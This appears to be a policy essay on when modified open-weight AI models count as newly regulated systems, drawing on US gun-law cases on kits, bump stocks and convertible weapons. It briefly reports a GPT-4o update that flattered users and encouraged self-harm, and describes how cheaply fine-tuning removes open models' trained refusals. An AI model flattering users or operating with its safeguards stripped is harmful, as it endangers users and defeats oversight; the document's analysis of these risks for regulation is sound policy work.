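# When Modifying an Open-Weight AI Model Creates a Newly Regulated System

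## Open-weight models, the ways people modify them, and the comparison with gun law

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and change. OpenAI and Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.AI have released open-weight models. Whoever downloads one can train it further, remove the features that make it refuse dangerous requests, or build software around it that lets it act on its own. The law must then determine whether the result is still the old model or a new system, and who is legally responsible for it. American gun law raises a similar question. For decades, legislators, regulators and judges have had to decide which of the unfinished guns, loose parts and easily altered pistols that people sell count as firearms.

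### What a release gives away

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. The largest models have a trillion or more. The developer sets the weights through training, which means running the model on a vast number of examples and adjusting the weights along the way. For a language model, the examples are text cut into tokens, each about the length of a short word. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, gave a similar explanation in a report required by Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in 2025. Most releases of downloadable models leave out the training data and training code, so "open-weight" is a more accurate name for them than the common "open source", as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

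A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers use it over the internet. The developer can check who the customers are, watch for abuse, and withdraw a bad version. OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025 after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which people were downloading from the Hugging Face platform more than three million times a month when the paper was written. OpenAI cannot withdraw that model in the same way, because deleting the files from Hugging Face would not delete the copies people have already downloaded. A developer can also release weights without a platform, as the French company Mistral AI did when it released Mixtral 8x7B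 over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

The original developer also cannot see or influence what happens once users copy the weights, alter them and host them elsewhere, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Large and heavily used models are a partial exception because, as NTIA observed, they tend to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be sent takedown requests. There is no such operator when a small model runs on a user's laptop.

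### Five ways to change a model

Regulators often measure a model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into training it. Engineers estimate it with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For every token, making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and calculating how to correct the parameter takes about four more operations. Many large models send each token through only part of their network, so the formula counts only active parameters, the ones a given token passes through.

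Training an open model with 500 billion active parameters on 34 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP (6 × 5 × 10^11 × 3.4 × 10^13), just over the 10^26 threshold that American lawmakers have favoured. Five kinds of modification matter for the law, and they differ enormously in how much compute they would take on a model of this size.

**A small fine-tune** adapts a model to a specialty. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a trained model's weights. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes, or a university might use text in a language that the developer neglected. This takes far less skill, money and computing power than building a model from scratch, which is much of why people want open weights.

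**Removal of safeguards.** Some safeguards are filters outside the model that screen its inputs and outputs, and whoever runs the model can leave them off. Others come from training the model to refuse requests, which later training can undo. Closed models also have weaknesses, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges safeguards much easier to remove when the weights are open. Casper and colleagues write that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Researchers are trying to build models that resist such tampering, and their papers often report resistance to thousands of hostile training examples. But when other teams have attacked the same defences, the best have lasted only several hundred training steps. Ordinary, harmless training data sometimes weakens safeguards too, so the hospital could end up with a less guarded model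 by accident.

**Heavy retraining** means training the model on trillions more tokens, which only a well-funded company can afford. The result may do things the original could not. The European Commission uses one third of the original compute as its guide to when a modifier takes on a developer's duties, and training the example model on another 12 trillion tokens would take slightly more than that.

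**Scaffolding** is software around the model, such as tools, memory, loops that let it keep working, and code that divides a task among several copies. It leaves the weights unchanged but may change what the system can do. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment with a model that researchers had kept from learning about biological threats. The model could still answer questions about them effectively when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. A scaffold with a search tool could retrieve that material by itself.

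**Merging and distilling.** Merging combines the weights of several models into one, often by some form of averaging, and needs no new data. Distilling trains a second model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of the first. The second model can gain much of the first one's ability without containing any of its weights, so an inspector who compares the two files may find no sign that they are related.

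The formula gives these rough figures for the example model:

| Modification | Do the weights change? | New training compute | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tune on 100 million tokens | Yes | 3 × 10^20 FLOP | 0.0003% |
| Removal of safeguards | Only if they are trained in | Often no more than a small fine-tune | Close to zero |
| Heavy retraining on 12 trillion tokens | Yes | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 35% |
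| Scaffolding | No | None | 0% |
| Merging with another model | Yes | Little or none | About 0% |
| Distilling into a model with 30 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens | A different model results | 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.18% |

Compute reflects the modifier's budget fairly well, but it is a poor guide to danger because removing safeguards, the change that worries security officials most, takes very little compute.

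### Why the label "new system" matters

A covered system is one to which a given law attaches duties, typically to test it, document it, report serious incidents and pay for harm it causes. If a modified model counts as a new covered system, those duties can fall on whoever modified it. Otherwise, they stay with the original developer or fall on nobody.

If every fine-tune created a new system, the hospital would have to do the safety testing expected of a frontier laboratory because it had trained a model on some clinical notes, and it would probably drop the project or ignore the law. If no modification ever created a new system, a developer's safety tests would cover a model that users had long since changed, and the company that changed it would have no obligations under the law.

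Casper and colleagues note that open models often pass through many stages of modification, across several jurisdictions, and that this makes it harder to establish who is accountable for a harm. For example, a Chinese company might release a model, an anonymous account might strip its safeguards, a hobbyist might merge the stripped version with another model, and an American start-up might sell the result. Flaws are also harder to fix, because a corrected version from the original developer reaches the start-up's customers only if the start-up adopts it.

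### Two gun statutes and their definitions

Congress passed the National Firearms Act in 1934 in response to gangland violence. The Act covers a short list of weapons that Congress thought especially dangerous, including machine guns, silencers and short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, but not ordinary handguns. It required registration and put a $200 tax on making or transferring a listed weapon, which was steep for its day. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that applies the gun statutes and classifies particular products under them, states in its *National Firearms Act* that Congress wanted to discourage the trade and had little interest in the revenue.

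Congress cut the 1934 Act's tax to zero for most listed weapons from January 2026, but kept it for machine guns and for "destructive devices" such as grenades. On August 5 a federal judge in Texas ruled that without a tax, the registration rules for the untaxed weapons had no basis in Congress's taxing power, as the gun-rights lawyer Halbrook (2026) reported in *$0 Tax Left NFA with No Constitutional Basis*. The ruling covers only the plaintiffs, according to OPB's *Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision* (2026). The dispute is about registration, not how the Act defines a weapon.

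The Gun Control Act of 1968 followed the assassinations of John F. Kennedy, Robert Kennedy and Martin Luther King Jr. It is the broader statute, and it regulates interstate commerce in firearms generally, requires firearms businesses to be licensed, and bars felons and certain others from buying guns.

The older law was designed to cover modification. The text of the 1934 Act, now in the *Internal Revenue Code*, defines "make" to include "altering". A man who saws a shotgun barrel down from 20 inches to 17 has therefore made a new regulated firearm, even though every piece came from a factory, because the Act covers shotguns with barrels under 18 inches. This is a bright-line test, a rule that depends on one checkable fact, in this case a barrel length that can be measured with a tape.

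Elsewhere the two statutes define things in four ways, each with a possible counterpart for AI.

Some definitions in gun law depend on what a weapon does, which lawyers would call a functional test. A machine gun, for example, is a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". A functional test for AI would cover, for example, any system that could break into a defended computer network unaided, regardless of how it was built or modified.

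Other gun-law definitions depend on what someone designed the thing to do. A broken machine gun is still a machine gun, because its maker designed it to fire automatically. A single part that converts an ordinary rifle into a machine gun counts as a machine gun by itself if it was "designed and intended solely and exclusively" for that purpose. An AI law could use a similar purpose test, which would depend on what the modifier trained the model to do or how the seller advertised it.

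The 1968 Act also defines as a firearm any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire a projectile by means of an explosive, and ATF's *Gun Control Act Definitions* gives a starter pistol as an example. The AI counterpart would be a model that is safe as released but that a buyer could make dangerous in an afternoon.

The last approach treats one part as if it were the whole regulated item. Under both statutes, the frame or receiver, roughly the body that houses the firing mechanism, can count as the regulated weapon with nothing attached. Someone who buys only a barrel, a grip and a trigger has not bought a firearm. ATF's regulation on frames and receivers also covers partly finished ones that a buyer can readily complete, and in 2025 the Supreme Court let the agency regulate at least some home-assembly kits. In AI, the obvious candidate is the weights, which would make filters and scaffolding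 accessories.

The 1968 Act joins its phrases with "or", so it covers a weapon that fires, one that its maker designed to fire but that does not, and one that the owner could readily convert to fire. Drafters of AI rules could also set several tests and make meeting any one of them enough, but the rules would then cover more people.

### Who compares AI with guns

The comparison with gun law is common in opinion writing and rarer in scholarship. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* surveys 55 analogies used for AI, including killer robots and nuclear weapons but not firearms. The survey also gives a reason to be careful with analogies. Courts and legislatures rely on them when a technology is new, even though an analogy cannot exactly be wrong, only more or less suitable for a given purpose.

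Most people who compare AI to guns are arguing about whether to restrict AI at all. *AI Should Not Be an Open Source Project* (2018) asked whether people should need a licence to own a computer, as they may for a firearm. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, wants a ban on open models that fail a safety assessment. He answers the objection that only bad actors would then have them by noting that governments have heard the same objection about guns, banned guns anyway, and in his view made the public safer. He adds that users have to get weights from a platform or run them on rented servers, and that American law can reach both. This last argument is persuasive for the largest models, but much less so for small ones and for any model already circulating on BitTorrent.

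The Australian analyst Wroe (2026), in *Spreading AI widely is right. Spreading it recklessly is a gamble*, likens giving everyone frontier AI to handing "very big guns" to 8.3 billion people in the hope that the good ones outshoot the bad. *AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment*, from the gun-rights newsletter Open Source Defense, argues that the right to bear arms is the best model for a right to build and own AI because it accepts that dangerous technology should be in many hands. Lawfare traces the argument that computer code is protected speech through a line of cases. A federal appeals judge drew on those cases in a dissent in a dispute over design files for 3D-printed guns, which, like model weights, are information that anyone can copy.

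MacCarthy, Wroe and Open Source Defense all leave out the question of what counts as a gun, which has taken the most work in gun law. For modified models, that question is the more useful part of the comparison, and it is relevant even if AI is less dangerous than a firearm.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The plainest difference is that models are much easier to copy than guns. A company that sells gun kits has to make and ship each one, and the police can seize them. One person who strips the safeguards from a model can supply everyone who wants the result, at practically no cost per copy. A rule that imposes duties at the point of sale will miss most of these transfers, since many involve no sale. Models also have no serial numbers. Researchers can sometimes trace a model's ancestry from its weights, and developers can embed identifying marks, but Casper and colleagues report that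 it is still difficult to make these marks both hard to notice and hard to remove.

Open models also have a far wider range of lawful uses than guns. They can translate medical advice, and a bank or clinic can run one on its own machines without sending private data to anyone. Security teams can adapt one to look for flaws in their own systems, and safety researchers can examine model internals that a developer would otherwise keep hidden. Tse and colleagues list these benefits and more, though Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, has an obvious interest in the subject. NTIA proposed judging open weights by marginal risk, meaning the danger they add beyond that of closed models and existing technology such as search engines. The same test suits modifications, because a regulator has little reason to act on a fine-tune that adds no danger beyond what the public could already download.

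The hardest problem in borrowing the gun definitions is that a model has no single function like firing a bullet. An examiner can find out in a minute whether a pistol shoots. A model may be harmless in chemistry but dangerous in hacking, and its performance varies with its instructions, its tools and how much further training it gets. Casper and colleagues found no settled procedure for testing how dangerous an open model becomes after people tamper with it, and the technical reports for most leading open models omit such tests.

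The phrase "readily converted" is also hard to apply to open models. In gun law it distinguishes a starter pistol that someone could drill out from a lump of metal that would need a machine shop. Converting an open model can take so little time and money that the phrase may not distinguish one model from another. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack taking minutes and costing tens of dollars might defeat even a model that resists thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues think the barrier is higher at the frontier, because the largest models need serious hardware and expertise just to run. If so, a model with 500 billion active parameters might be readily convertible for a company with a data centre contract but not for a teenager with a laptop, and a law that used the phrase would have to specify whose skill and equipment count.

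## Gun kits: when an unfinished product already counts as a firearm

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) is the leading case on what "readily converted" means. It concerned kits that people buy and assemble into guns at home. The Court voted 7–2 to uphold a rule ATF issued in 2022 to bring such kits under the Gun Control Act.

When Congress passed the Act in 1968, the equipment for making a reliable gun at home cost too much for most people. 3D printing and stronger plastics changed that, and companies began to sell kits of parts, some of them nearly complete. Some sellers considered a kit not to be a firearm until the buyer finished it, so they sold kits without a licence, a background check, sales records or a serial number. The finished weapons are called "ghost guns" because investigators can almost never trace them. Law enforcement agencies asked the federal government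 to trace about 1,600 in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021.

### The statute and the 2022 rule

Two clauses in the Act's definition of a firearm matter here. The first covers weapons that fire, are designed to fire, or "may readily be converted" to fire, and it expressly includes starter guns. The second covers "the frame or receiver of any such weapon" (handguns have frames and long guns have receivers). Congress did not mention design or ready conversion in the second clause, and much of the litigation has been about that omission.

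ATF's rule broadened the agency's reading of both clauses, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). A kit now counts as a firearm if a buyer can readily turn it into a working gun, and a partly complete frame or receiver counts if a buyer can readily finish it. Raw material, such as a block of metal, is exempt until it is "clearly identifiable" as an unfinished part of a weapon. When ATF classifies an unfinished part, it may consider the tools, jigs (guides that show the buyer where to drill and cut), instructions and marketing that the seller supplies with it.

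The rule defines "readily" as "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy" and lists eight factors for ATF to weigh: time, ease, expertise, equipment, availability of further parts, expense, how much of the object has to change, and whether the work would ruin it.

### The kit that took 21 minutes

Gun makers and hobbyists sued before ATF could enforce the rule. Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, struck it down. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for the region, largely agreed and held that no kit could be a firearm, however complete. In the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch tested that claim against one product, Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which contained every part of a Glock-style semiautomatic pistol. In an ATF test, a person who had never seen the kit made a gun from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and instructions from public YouTube videos.

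Gorsuch read the first clause as having two requirements. The object must be a "weapon", and it must fire, be designed to fire, or be readily convertible to fire. Some industrial tools meet the second requirement because they drive out a projectile with an explosive charge, but they fall outside the Act because they are not instruments of combat and so fail the first.

Gorsuch began with ordinary language to show that a box of parts can be a weapon. Linguists call words for things people make "artifact nouns." These words usually identify a thing by its intended function, and people use them for unfinished things when that function is plain. A writer asks a friend to read her novel when she has only a draft, and someone home from IKEA says he has bought a table before he has opened the box. A rifle taken apart for cleaning is still a weapon. Gorsuch thought the word "weapon" also fitted the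 kit, because it had all its parts and an unmistakable purpose.

Congress listed starter guns among the weapons the Act covers, even though they fire blanks at sporting events and their makers deliberately block the barrels. Since starter guns cannot fire bullets and nobody designed them to, Gorsuch concluded that they must be on the list because people can readily convert them. An appeals court had earlier found that someone with no special knowledge could do this in under an hour with a power tool from a hardware store. Turning the Polymer80 kit into a working gun took no more time, skill or equipment, so the kit also counted as readily convertible.

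The comparison establishes that a product as easy to convert as a starter gun is covered, but it does not make an hour the maximum conversion time. A kit that took three hours might still qualify, and the opinion contains no guidance on how a court should decide such a case.

The Court also held that the second clause covers some unfinished frames. Polymer80 sold one that differed from a finished frame mainly in having a few extra plastic tabs, which a novice could remove in minutes before drilling some holes. "What else would you call it?" Gorsuch asked. He added that ATF had treated frames no more complete than this one as firearms for decades, and that the plaintiffs had said they did not object to that practice.

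Gorsuch accepted that this reasoning has a limit, and compared the difficulty of finding it to the problem of the heap. Someone who takes grains from a heap of sand one at a time will eventually have no heap, though it is hard to say which grain made the difference. In the same way, a few lines are not a novel, a pile of logs is not a table, and some kits lack so many parts or need so much work that nobody could fairly call them weapons. He did not say how incomplete a kit must be before it stops counting as a weapon.

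### What a facial challenge leaves undecided

He could avoid the question because the plaintiffs had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a rule as a whole rather than its application to a particular product. The U.S. Supreme Court took it as undisputed that such a challenge fails if the rule is lawful in at least some cases, so finding one kit and one frame that the Act covered was enough to uphold the rule. The maker of a less complete kit can still argue in court that its product falls outside the Act.

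Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented, thought this was the wrong way to test a definition. He argued that if a statute defined a motorcycle as a motor-powered, two-wheeled vehicle with pedals, a regulation that added every other motorised vehicle would be wrong even though it covered motorcycles correctly. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting separately, agreed that the rule was valid for the two Polymer80 products. But he doubted that a test developed for challenges to statutes should apply to an agency's rules, and he objected that the parties had barely argued the point. *VanDerStok* is therefore strong authority on the kits that are easiest to assemble, but much weaker authority on the rest than the seven-to-two vote might suggest.

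### Jigs, and the worry about ordinary rifles

Thomas's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court included an ATF picture of two unfinished receivers, neither machined in the areas that matter. The one that came with a jig and drill bits counted as a firearm under the rule, while the one sold alone did not. Thomas argued that separate objects cannot change what a piece of metal is, and that a seller's marketing certainly cannot. He noted that before 2022 ATF had looked only at how complete the part itself was. He also argued that Congress wrote about ready conversion for weapons and about combinations of parts for silencers, but included neither in the second clause, which covers frames and receivers. ATF had made the same argument in a court filing in 2021. The majority left the question of jigs for "another day".

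Thomas's argument is a serious reading of the second clause, but it accounts less well for what buyers can do. A jig can let a careful amateur do work that would otherwise take a machinist, so a test of ready conversion that ignored jigs would misjudge how readily a product can be converted.

Thomas also cited a 1992 case about a pistol that its maker sold with a conversion kit. The buyer could use the parts to build a short-barrelled rifle, which the National Firearms Act covers, but could also use them lawfully. The justices who wrote the main opinion found the statute ambiguous and, because it carried criminal penalties, resolved the doubt in the maker's favour. Thomas would have resolved any doubt about gun kits the same way.

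Another worry was about the AR-15, the most popular rifle in the United States. A machine gun's receiver counts as a machine gun by itself, and ATF's regulations give "frame or receiver" the same meaning under both Acts. People can convert an AR-15 to automatic fire with cheap bits of metal, even coat hangers. Thomas reasoned that if a part already counts as whatever someone could readily make it into, every AR-15 contains a machine-gun receiver and millions of owners are committing a crime. Gorsuch answered that the two Acts are worded differently and address different problems, and that the government itself said AR-15 receivers did not qualify. His answer probably settles the matter for now, though it depends partly on the government not changing its position.

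### Fair notice and asking in advance

Justice Brett Kavanaugh of the U.S. Supreme Court joined the majority but wrote separately about sellers who act in good faith. The line between a covered kit and an exempt one is "not entirely clear", he wrote, and the penalties include prison. He took some comfort from the word "willfully", which means that to convict someone of breaking the rules on licences, records or serial numbers, prosecutors have to prove that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. For background-check violations, they only have to prove that the seller acted "knowingly", meaning that he knew the facts, whatever he believed about the law. The government had told the Court that it would probably not charge a seller who was unaware of breaking the law, and Kavanaugh expected it to keep to that position.

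Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought the concern was unfounded. Gun businesses have operated under the Act for more than half a century, she wrote, and a company that is unsure about a product can ask ATF to classify it before selling it. Failing to ask might even be evidence of wilfulness.

Advance classification gives a company only limited certainty. The applicant has to submit any jigs, instructions and marketing that go with the product, and ATF warns in its letters that the classification can change if the seller adds such items later. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2022 rule also cancelled earlier decisions that had cleared particular unfinished frames and kits. A company that had built its business on one of those decisions could no longer rely on it.

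### Receivers sold without a jig

A year before the Supreme Court ruled, a federal court in San Francisco heard *California v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms, and Explosives*, in which the state and the Giffords Law Center, a gun-control group, argued that ATF had regulated too little in the same rule. They objected to an example about blanks for AR-type receivers. ATF said that a blank was not a receiver if it had no machining in the cavity that holds the trigger mechanism and the seller supplied no jig, tools or instructions, though one hole drilled or marked in the right place would have made it a firearm.

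Buyers could easily get the jig somewhere else. The company Juggernaut Tactical told customers on its website that it could ship blanks to their doors without a licensed dealer, and it offered jig kits in the same passage.

Judge Edward Chen struck down the example in February 2024, partly because ATF had not considered how long the conversion takes, the first factor on its own list. An expert for the plaintiffs estimated one to three hours. ATF's staff had averaged an hour and a half to three hours with a jig, and one officer spent four and a half hours on his first attempt and did a poor job. Chen did not decide whether that was quick enough to count as "readily" and sent the question back to the agency.

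His other reason was that ATF had ignored how easy it is to buy a jig from a third party. The agency replied that criminal law already bars a seller from splitting one sale into two or conspiring with another seller. Chen pointed out that those laws don't cover a customer who buys the blank from one shop and the jig from another, unconnected shop, which he thought was the most likely case. He thought ATF should ask whether the buyer could readily finish the part, wherever the tools came from.

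The cases that Chen discussed also show how much time "readily" can cover. Under the similar phrase "readily restored" in the National Firearms Act, one appeals court had accepted a restoration that took two hours with ordinary tools, and others had accepted as much as six to eight hours with particular machinery. One of those courts said the right amount of time depends on the object, because a car might count as readily restored after ten hours and $500 of work, but a skateboard would not. An AR-type blank takes one to three hours to finish, which is longer than a starter gun takes to convert, so *VanDerStok* does not settle the blank's status.

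Chen rejected two of the plaintiffs' other arguments. The first was that a blank is "designed" to function as a receiver because nobody would make one for any other reason. He accepted ATF's narrower reading, under which the question is what the object is designed to do in its current state, not what a buyer may later turn it into. The second was that ATF had set an arbitrary limit by letting manufacturers cut a recess of up to 0.800 inches next to the trigger cavity. Chen upheld this bright-line limit because ATF could tie it to a physical feature of the rifle, as a longer cut would break into the cavity itself.

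### The Texas ruling of August 2026

*VanDerStok* addressed whether Congress had given ATF the power to make the rule, not whether the rule was constitutional, and the case went back to Judge O'Connor. In April 2026 the remaining plaintiffs asked him for judgment on constitutional grounds, as the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group and one of the plaintiffs, announced in *SAF Files Motion in Case Challenging ATF's Frame and Receiver Rule* (2026). Its co-plaintiff, Defense Distributed, sells unfinished frames and has published designs for 3D-printed guns. On August 17 O'Connor ruled for the plaintiffs and declared the rule's definitions of "firearm" and "frame or receiver" unconstitutional.

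One ground was the Second Amendment, under which the government has to show that a gun restriction fits the country's historical tradition. Its lawyers cited colonial laws on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder. According to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide...* (2026), O'Connor found those laws a poor match because they were meant to prevent explosions and defective products, while ATF's rule is meant to help police trace guns and keep them from people barred from owning them. He also wrote that making guns at home was common in early America.

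The other ground was vagueness, which violates the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. O'Connor objected that the eight factors never establish when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a firearm. In a passage quoted by the gun site CAT Outdoors, he wrote that the decision is "left to the subjective determination of the ATF". Defense Distributed (2025) had argued in an earlier brief that the phrase "clearly identifiable" was also vague. While drafting the rule, ATF had considered but rejected suggestions to set firmer limits by attaching minimum times or percentages of completion to the factors.

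According to *Federal Judge Rules ATF Frame-and-Receiver Rule Unconstitutional in Defense Distributed Case*, however, O'Connor rejected the plaintiffs' administrative-law claims, finding that ATF had adequately explained its change of position by citing new technology and crime data.

His injunction protects only Defense Distributed and the foundation's current and future members, and only for four of the company's products, one of them a build kit. Everyone else still has to follow the rule, according to The Signal's *Federal judge strikes down Biden-era 'ghost gun' restrictions* (2026). The gun-control group Everytown Law called the decision "egregiously wrong" and said it expected the Justice Department to appeal promptly. The department had continued to defend the rule under President Trump, according to Reuters's *Biden-era 'ghost guns' restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules*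 (2026). ATF had moved in April to rescind two other Biden-era rules, on pistol braces and on who must have a dealer's licence, according to News2A's *District Court Permanently Vacates ATF's Biden-Era 'Engaged in the Business' Rule*.

This is one trial judge's view, in a case where the Supreme Court had already reversed him once, and other courts may well disagree. His Second Amendment reasoning would not apply to AI, but his vagueness reasoning could, because any AI law that carries penalties has to give fair notice. Justice Kavanaugh had raised a milder form of the same concern while voting to uphold the rule.

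### What would be the starter gun for open weights?

Under Gorsuch's method, a court must decide that a noun like "weapon" fits the unfinished product before it considers how readily the product can be converted, and most open-weight models would fail at that first step. A kit called "Buy Build Shoot" has an obvious purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose, and nobody would naturally call it an unfinished cyberweapon just because a buyer could turn it into one. It is more like the 1992 pistol and its conversion kit, which had both lawful and unlawful uses. A model that someone had trained on malware and advertised to criminals would be different, even if it did not yet work well. To cover general-purpose models, legislators would have to use a neutral word such as "model" and then specify what dangerous ability the conversion has to produce.

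The best AI counterpart to the starter gun is a well-known open-weight model whose developer trained it to refuse dangerous requests, and whose refusals outsiders have removed at a known cost. The two are fairly similar because each maker deliberately blocked something that a user can unblock. But a drilled-out starter gun always fires bullets, whereas the danger of a model without refusals depends on the abilities it already had. A small model with little knowledge of chemistry would not help a poisoner much, even without refusals. A yardstick for models would therefore have to measure what the converted model can do as well as the effort of converting it.

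The effort needed to convert a model also changes faster than the effort needed to finish a gun kit. If a law covered any model that was as easy to convert as one named model, hobbyists would practise on the named model and publish better tools for it, and its conversion time might fall from a day to ten minutes. The law would then no longer cover a rival that still took an hour, even though the rival had not become any safer. It would be better for the law to specify the original effort in hours, dollars and hardware.

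ATF's eight factors translate quite well:

| ATF's factor | Possible meaning for an open-weight model |
|---|---|
| Time | Hours of work before the model gives the dangerous help |
| Ease | Whether a ready-made script is enough or the modifier has to experiment |
| Expertise | Whether it takes a machine-learning engineer or someone who can follow a guide |
| Equipment | A laptop, a rented server or a data centre |
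| Availability of parts | Whether anyone can download the necessary data and tools |
| Expense | The computing bill |
| Scope | How much new training the change needs, compared with the original |
| Feasibility | Whether the model loses its other abilities in the process |

Under ATF's test, a product that needs only a small change to become a firearm has a stronger case for being regulated as sold. Under a compute threshold for modifiers of AI models, a small change probably creates no new duties for the modifier. The first approach regulates the seller and the second regulates the modifier, so a law could use both.

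A partly trained model is the closest AI equivalent of a receiver blank. If a law applied at 10^26 FLOP, a developer could stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 and release the weights with the data and scripts for the last 1 percent. A rule that counted only the developer's own compute would not cover that release, but a court that followed Gorsuch's reasoning might call it an unfinished version of the regulated model, much like the Polymer80 frame with its plastic tabs.

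It is harder to say whether public tools and recipes count as jigs. Under Thomas's view, they never would, and only the weights would matter. ATF's approach would count a recipe if the developer supplied it, which at least makes the developer responsible only for its own conduct. But that rule would miss the most common case, in which someone downloads a model from one account and a script from another, like Chen's customer with two unconnected shops. Chen's approach would count anything that is easy to get. *VanDerStok* gives that approach some support, since the 21-minute test relied on public YouTube videos that the Court treated as part of the ordinary background.

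Chen's approach is the most accurate about what a downloader can do, and it would probably classify a large share of open-weight models as readily convertible. It would also let a stranger change a model's legal status years after release by posting a better script. A fair version would judge a model by the tools public on its release day and hold whoever carries out a later conversion responsible for it. Developers would then have good reason to ask for a classification in advance, as Sotomayor suggested for gun makers. A bad answer after release would come too late, because a developer cannot withdraw published weights the way a gun company can stop shipping.

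## Bump stocks and pistol braces: an exact test and a many-factor test in court

Congress defined machine guns more exactly than it defined convertible weapons. Under the National Firearms Act, a weapon is a machine gun if it automatically fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". A semiautomatic rifle reloads itself but fires only once each time the shooter works the trigger, so it is not a machine gun. The difference matters to owners because in 1986 Congress made it a crime to possess or transfer a machine gun, with some exceptions.

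The definition of a machine gun has separate clauses for parts. A single part for converting a weapon into a machine gun must be designed "solely and exclusively" for that use. A combination of parts need only be "designed and intended" for conversion, according to the official text on govinfo, the federal government's publishing site. The definition also covers a full set of machine-gun parts in one person's possession, even if they are unassembled. The best-known conversion part is the auto sear, which lets an AR-15-style rifle keep firing while the shooter holds the trigger back.

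### The bump-stock case

A bump stock replaces the part of a semiautomatic rifle that rests against the shoulder and lets the rest of the gun slide back and forth. The shooter keeps one finger still and pushes the gun forward with the other hand, so the trigger meets the finger again after each recoil. An ordinary person can fire an AR-15 about 60 times a minute and a professional sport shooter up to 180, according to the dissent in the Supreme Court's *Garland v. Cargill* (2024). A bump stock raises the rate to between 400 and 800 rounds a minute. The military's M16 fires 700 to 950 rounds a minute in automatic mode.

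ATF had decided more than ten times, under several administrations, that a rifle with a bump stock was not a machine gun. In October 2017 a man using bump stocks fired hundreds of rounds into a concert crowd in Las Vegas, killing 58 people and wounding more than 500. Members of Congress proposed bans, but none passed. ATF then reversed its position at President Trump's direction. Its 2018 rule gave owners 90 days to destroy their bump stocks or hand them in. Michael Cargill handed in two under protest and sued.

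He won by six votes to three. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, read "function of the trigger" as the physical movement by which a trigger sets off a shot. He went through an AR-15's firing cycle in six diagrams and concluded that the trigger has to reset before each new shot, with or without a bump stock. The accessory only shortens the time between one function of the trigger and the next, much as a very fast finger would. ATF accepted that a shooter who gets the same effect by hand, without an accessory, is not firing a machine gun, and Thomas thought this was inconsistent with treating the bump stock as a conversion.

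He added that even if a long burst were a single function of the trigger, the gun would not be firing "automatically", because the shooter has to keep pushing forward with the right amount of force. He compared the gun to the Ithaca Model 37, a shotgun that fires repeatedly if the shooter holds the trigger down and keeps working the pump. ATF agreed that the shotgun was not automatic.

Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, read "a function of the trigger" as the human act that starts the firing. On that reading, someone with a bump stock acts once and then only maintains pressure. An M16 also needs constant pressure, but on the trigger rather than the body of the gun. She had good historical evidence, since the president of the National Rifle Association, who proposed the phrase to Congress in 1934, used it interchangeably with "a single pull of the trigger". She cited the rates of fire to show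 that Congress had been worried about guns that shoot faster than a person can pull a trigger. Thomas replied that Congress could have written a rate of fire into the definition but had not.

Justice Alito joined the majority, but he conceded that the Congress of 1934 would have seen no material difference between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock. He thought Congress should amend the law and might already have done so if ATF had kept to its earlier view.

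Thomas and Sotomayor both applied a functional test, but they disagreed about whether the function was the trigger's or the shooter's. A drafter of AI rules could leave the same question open without noticing. Suppose a law covered any AI agent that takes more than one action for each click of approval, and a company sold an add-on that clicks "approve" every second for as long as the user keeps a hand on the mouse. Under Thomas's approach, the law probably wouldn't cover the agent, because it still takes one action per click, but under Sotomayor's it would, because the user does one thing and the agent keeps going.

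### Products built to stay just outside

Bump-stock sellers knew the definition well. Sotomayor quoted one that advertised its products as "the closest you can get to full auto and still be legal". Some bump stocks use an internal spring to push the rifle forward. ATF classified one of these, the Akins Accelerator, as a machine gun, and an appeals court upheld that decision in 2009. With the kind of stock in Cargill's case, the shooter's arm pushes the rifle forward instead, and that difference was enough to keep the product legal.

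ATF removed the bump-stock wording from its regulations on May 6, 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). The deleted sentences covered bump stocks with and without a spring, although the Supreme Court had ruled only on those without one. For those with a spring, ATF will now rely on the statute and court decisions. It expects manufacturers to make at least 62,084 bump stocks a year, worth about $20 million. Owners handed in only about 965 after the 2018 rule, though they could also destroy them.

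Forced-reset triggers are a harder case. The device pushes the trigger back against the shooter's finger after each shot, so a shooter who keeps pressing gets continuous fire. Sotomayor wrote that firing with one feels much like firing an M16, yet the trigger moves for every shot.

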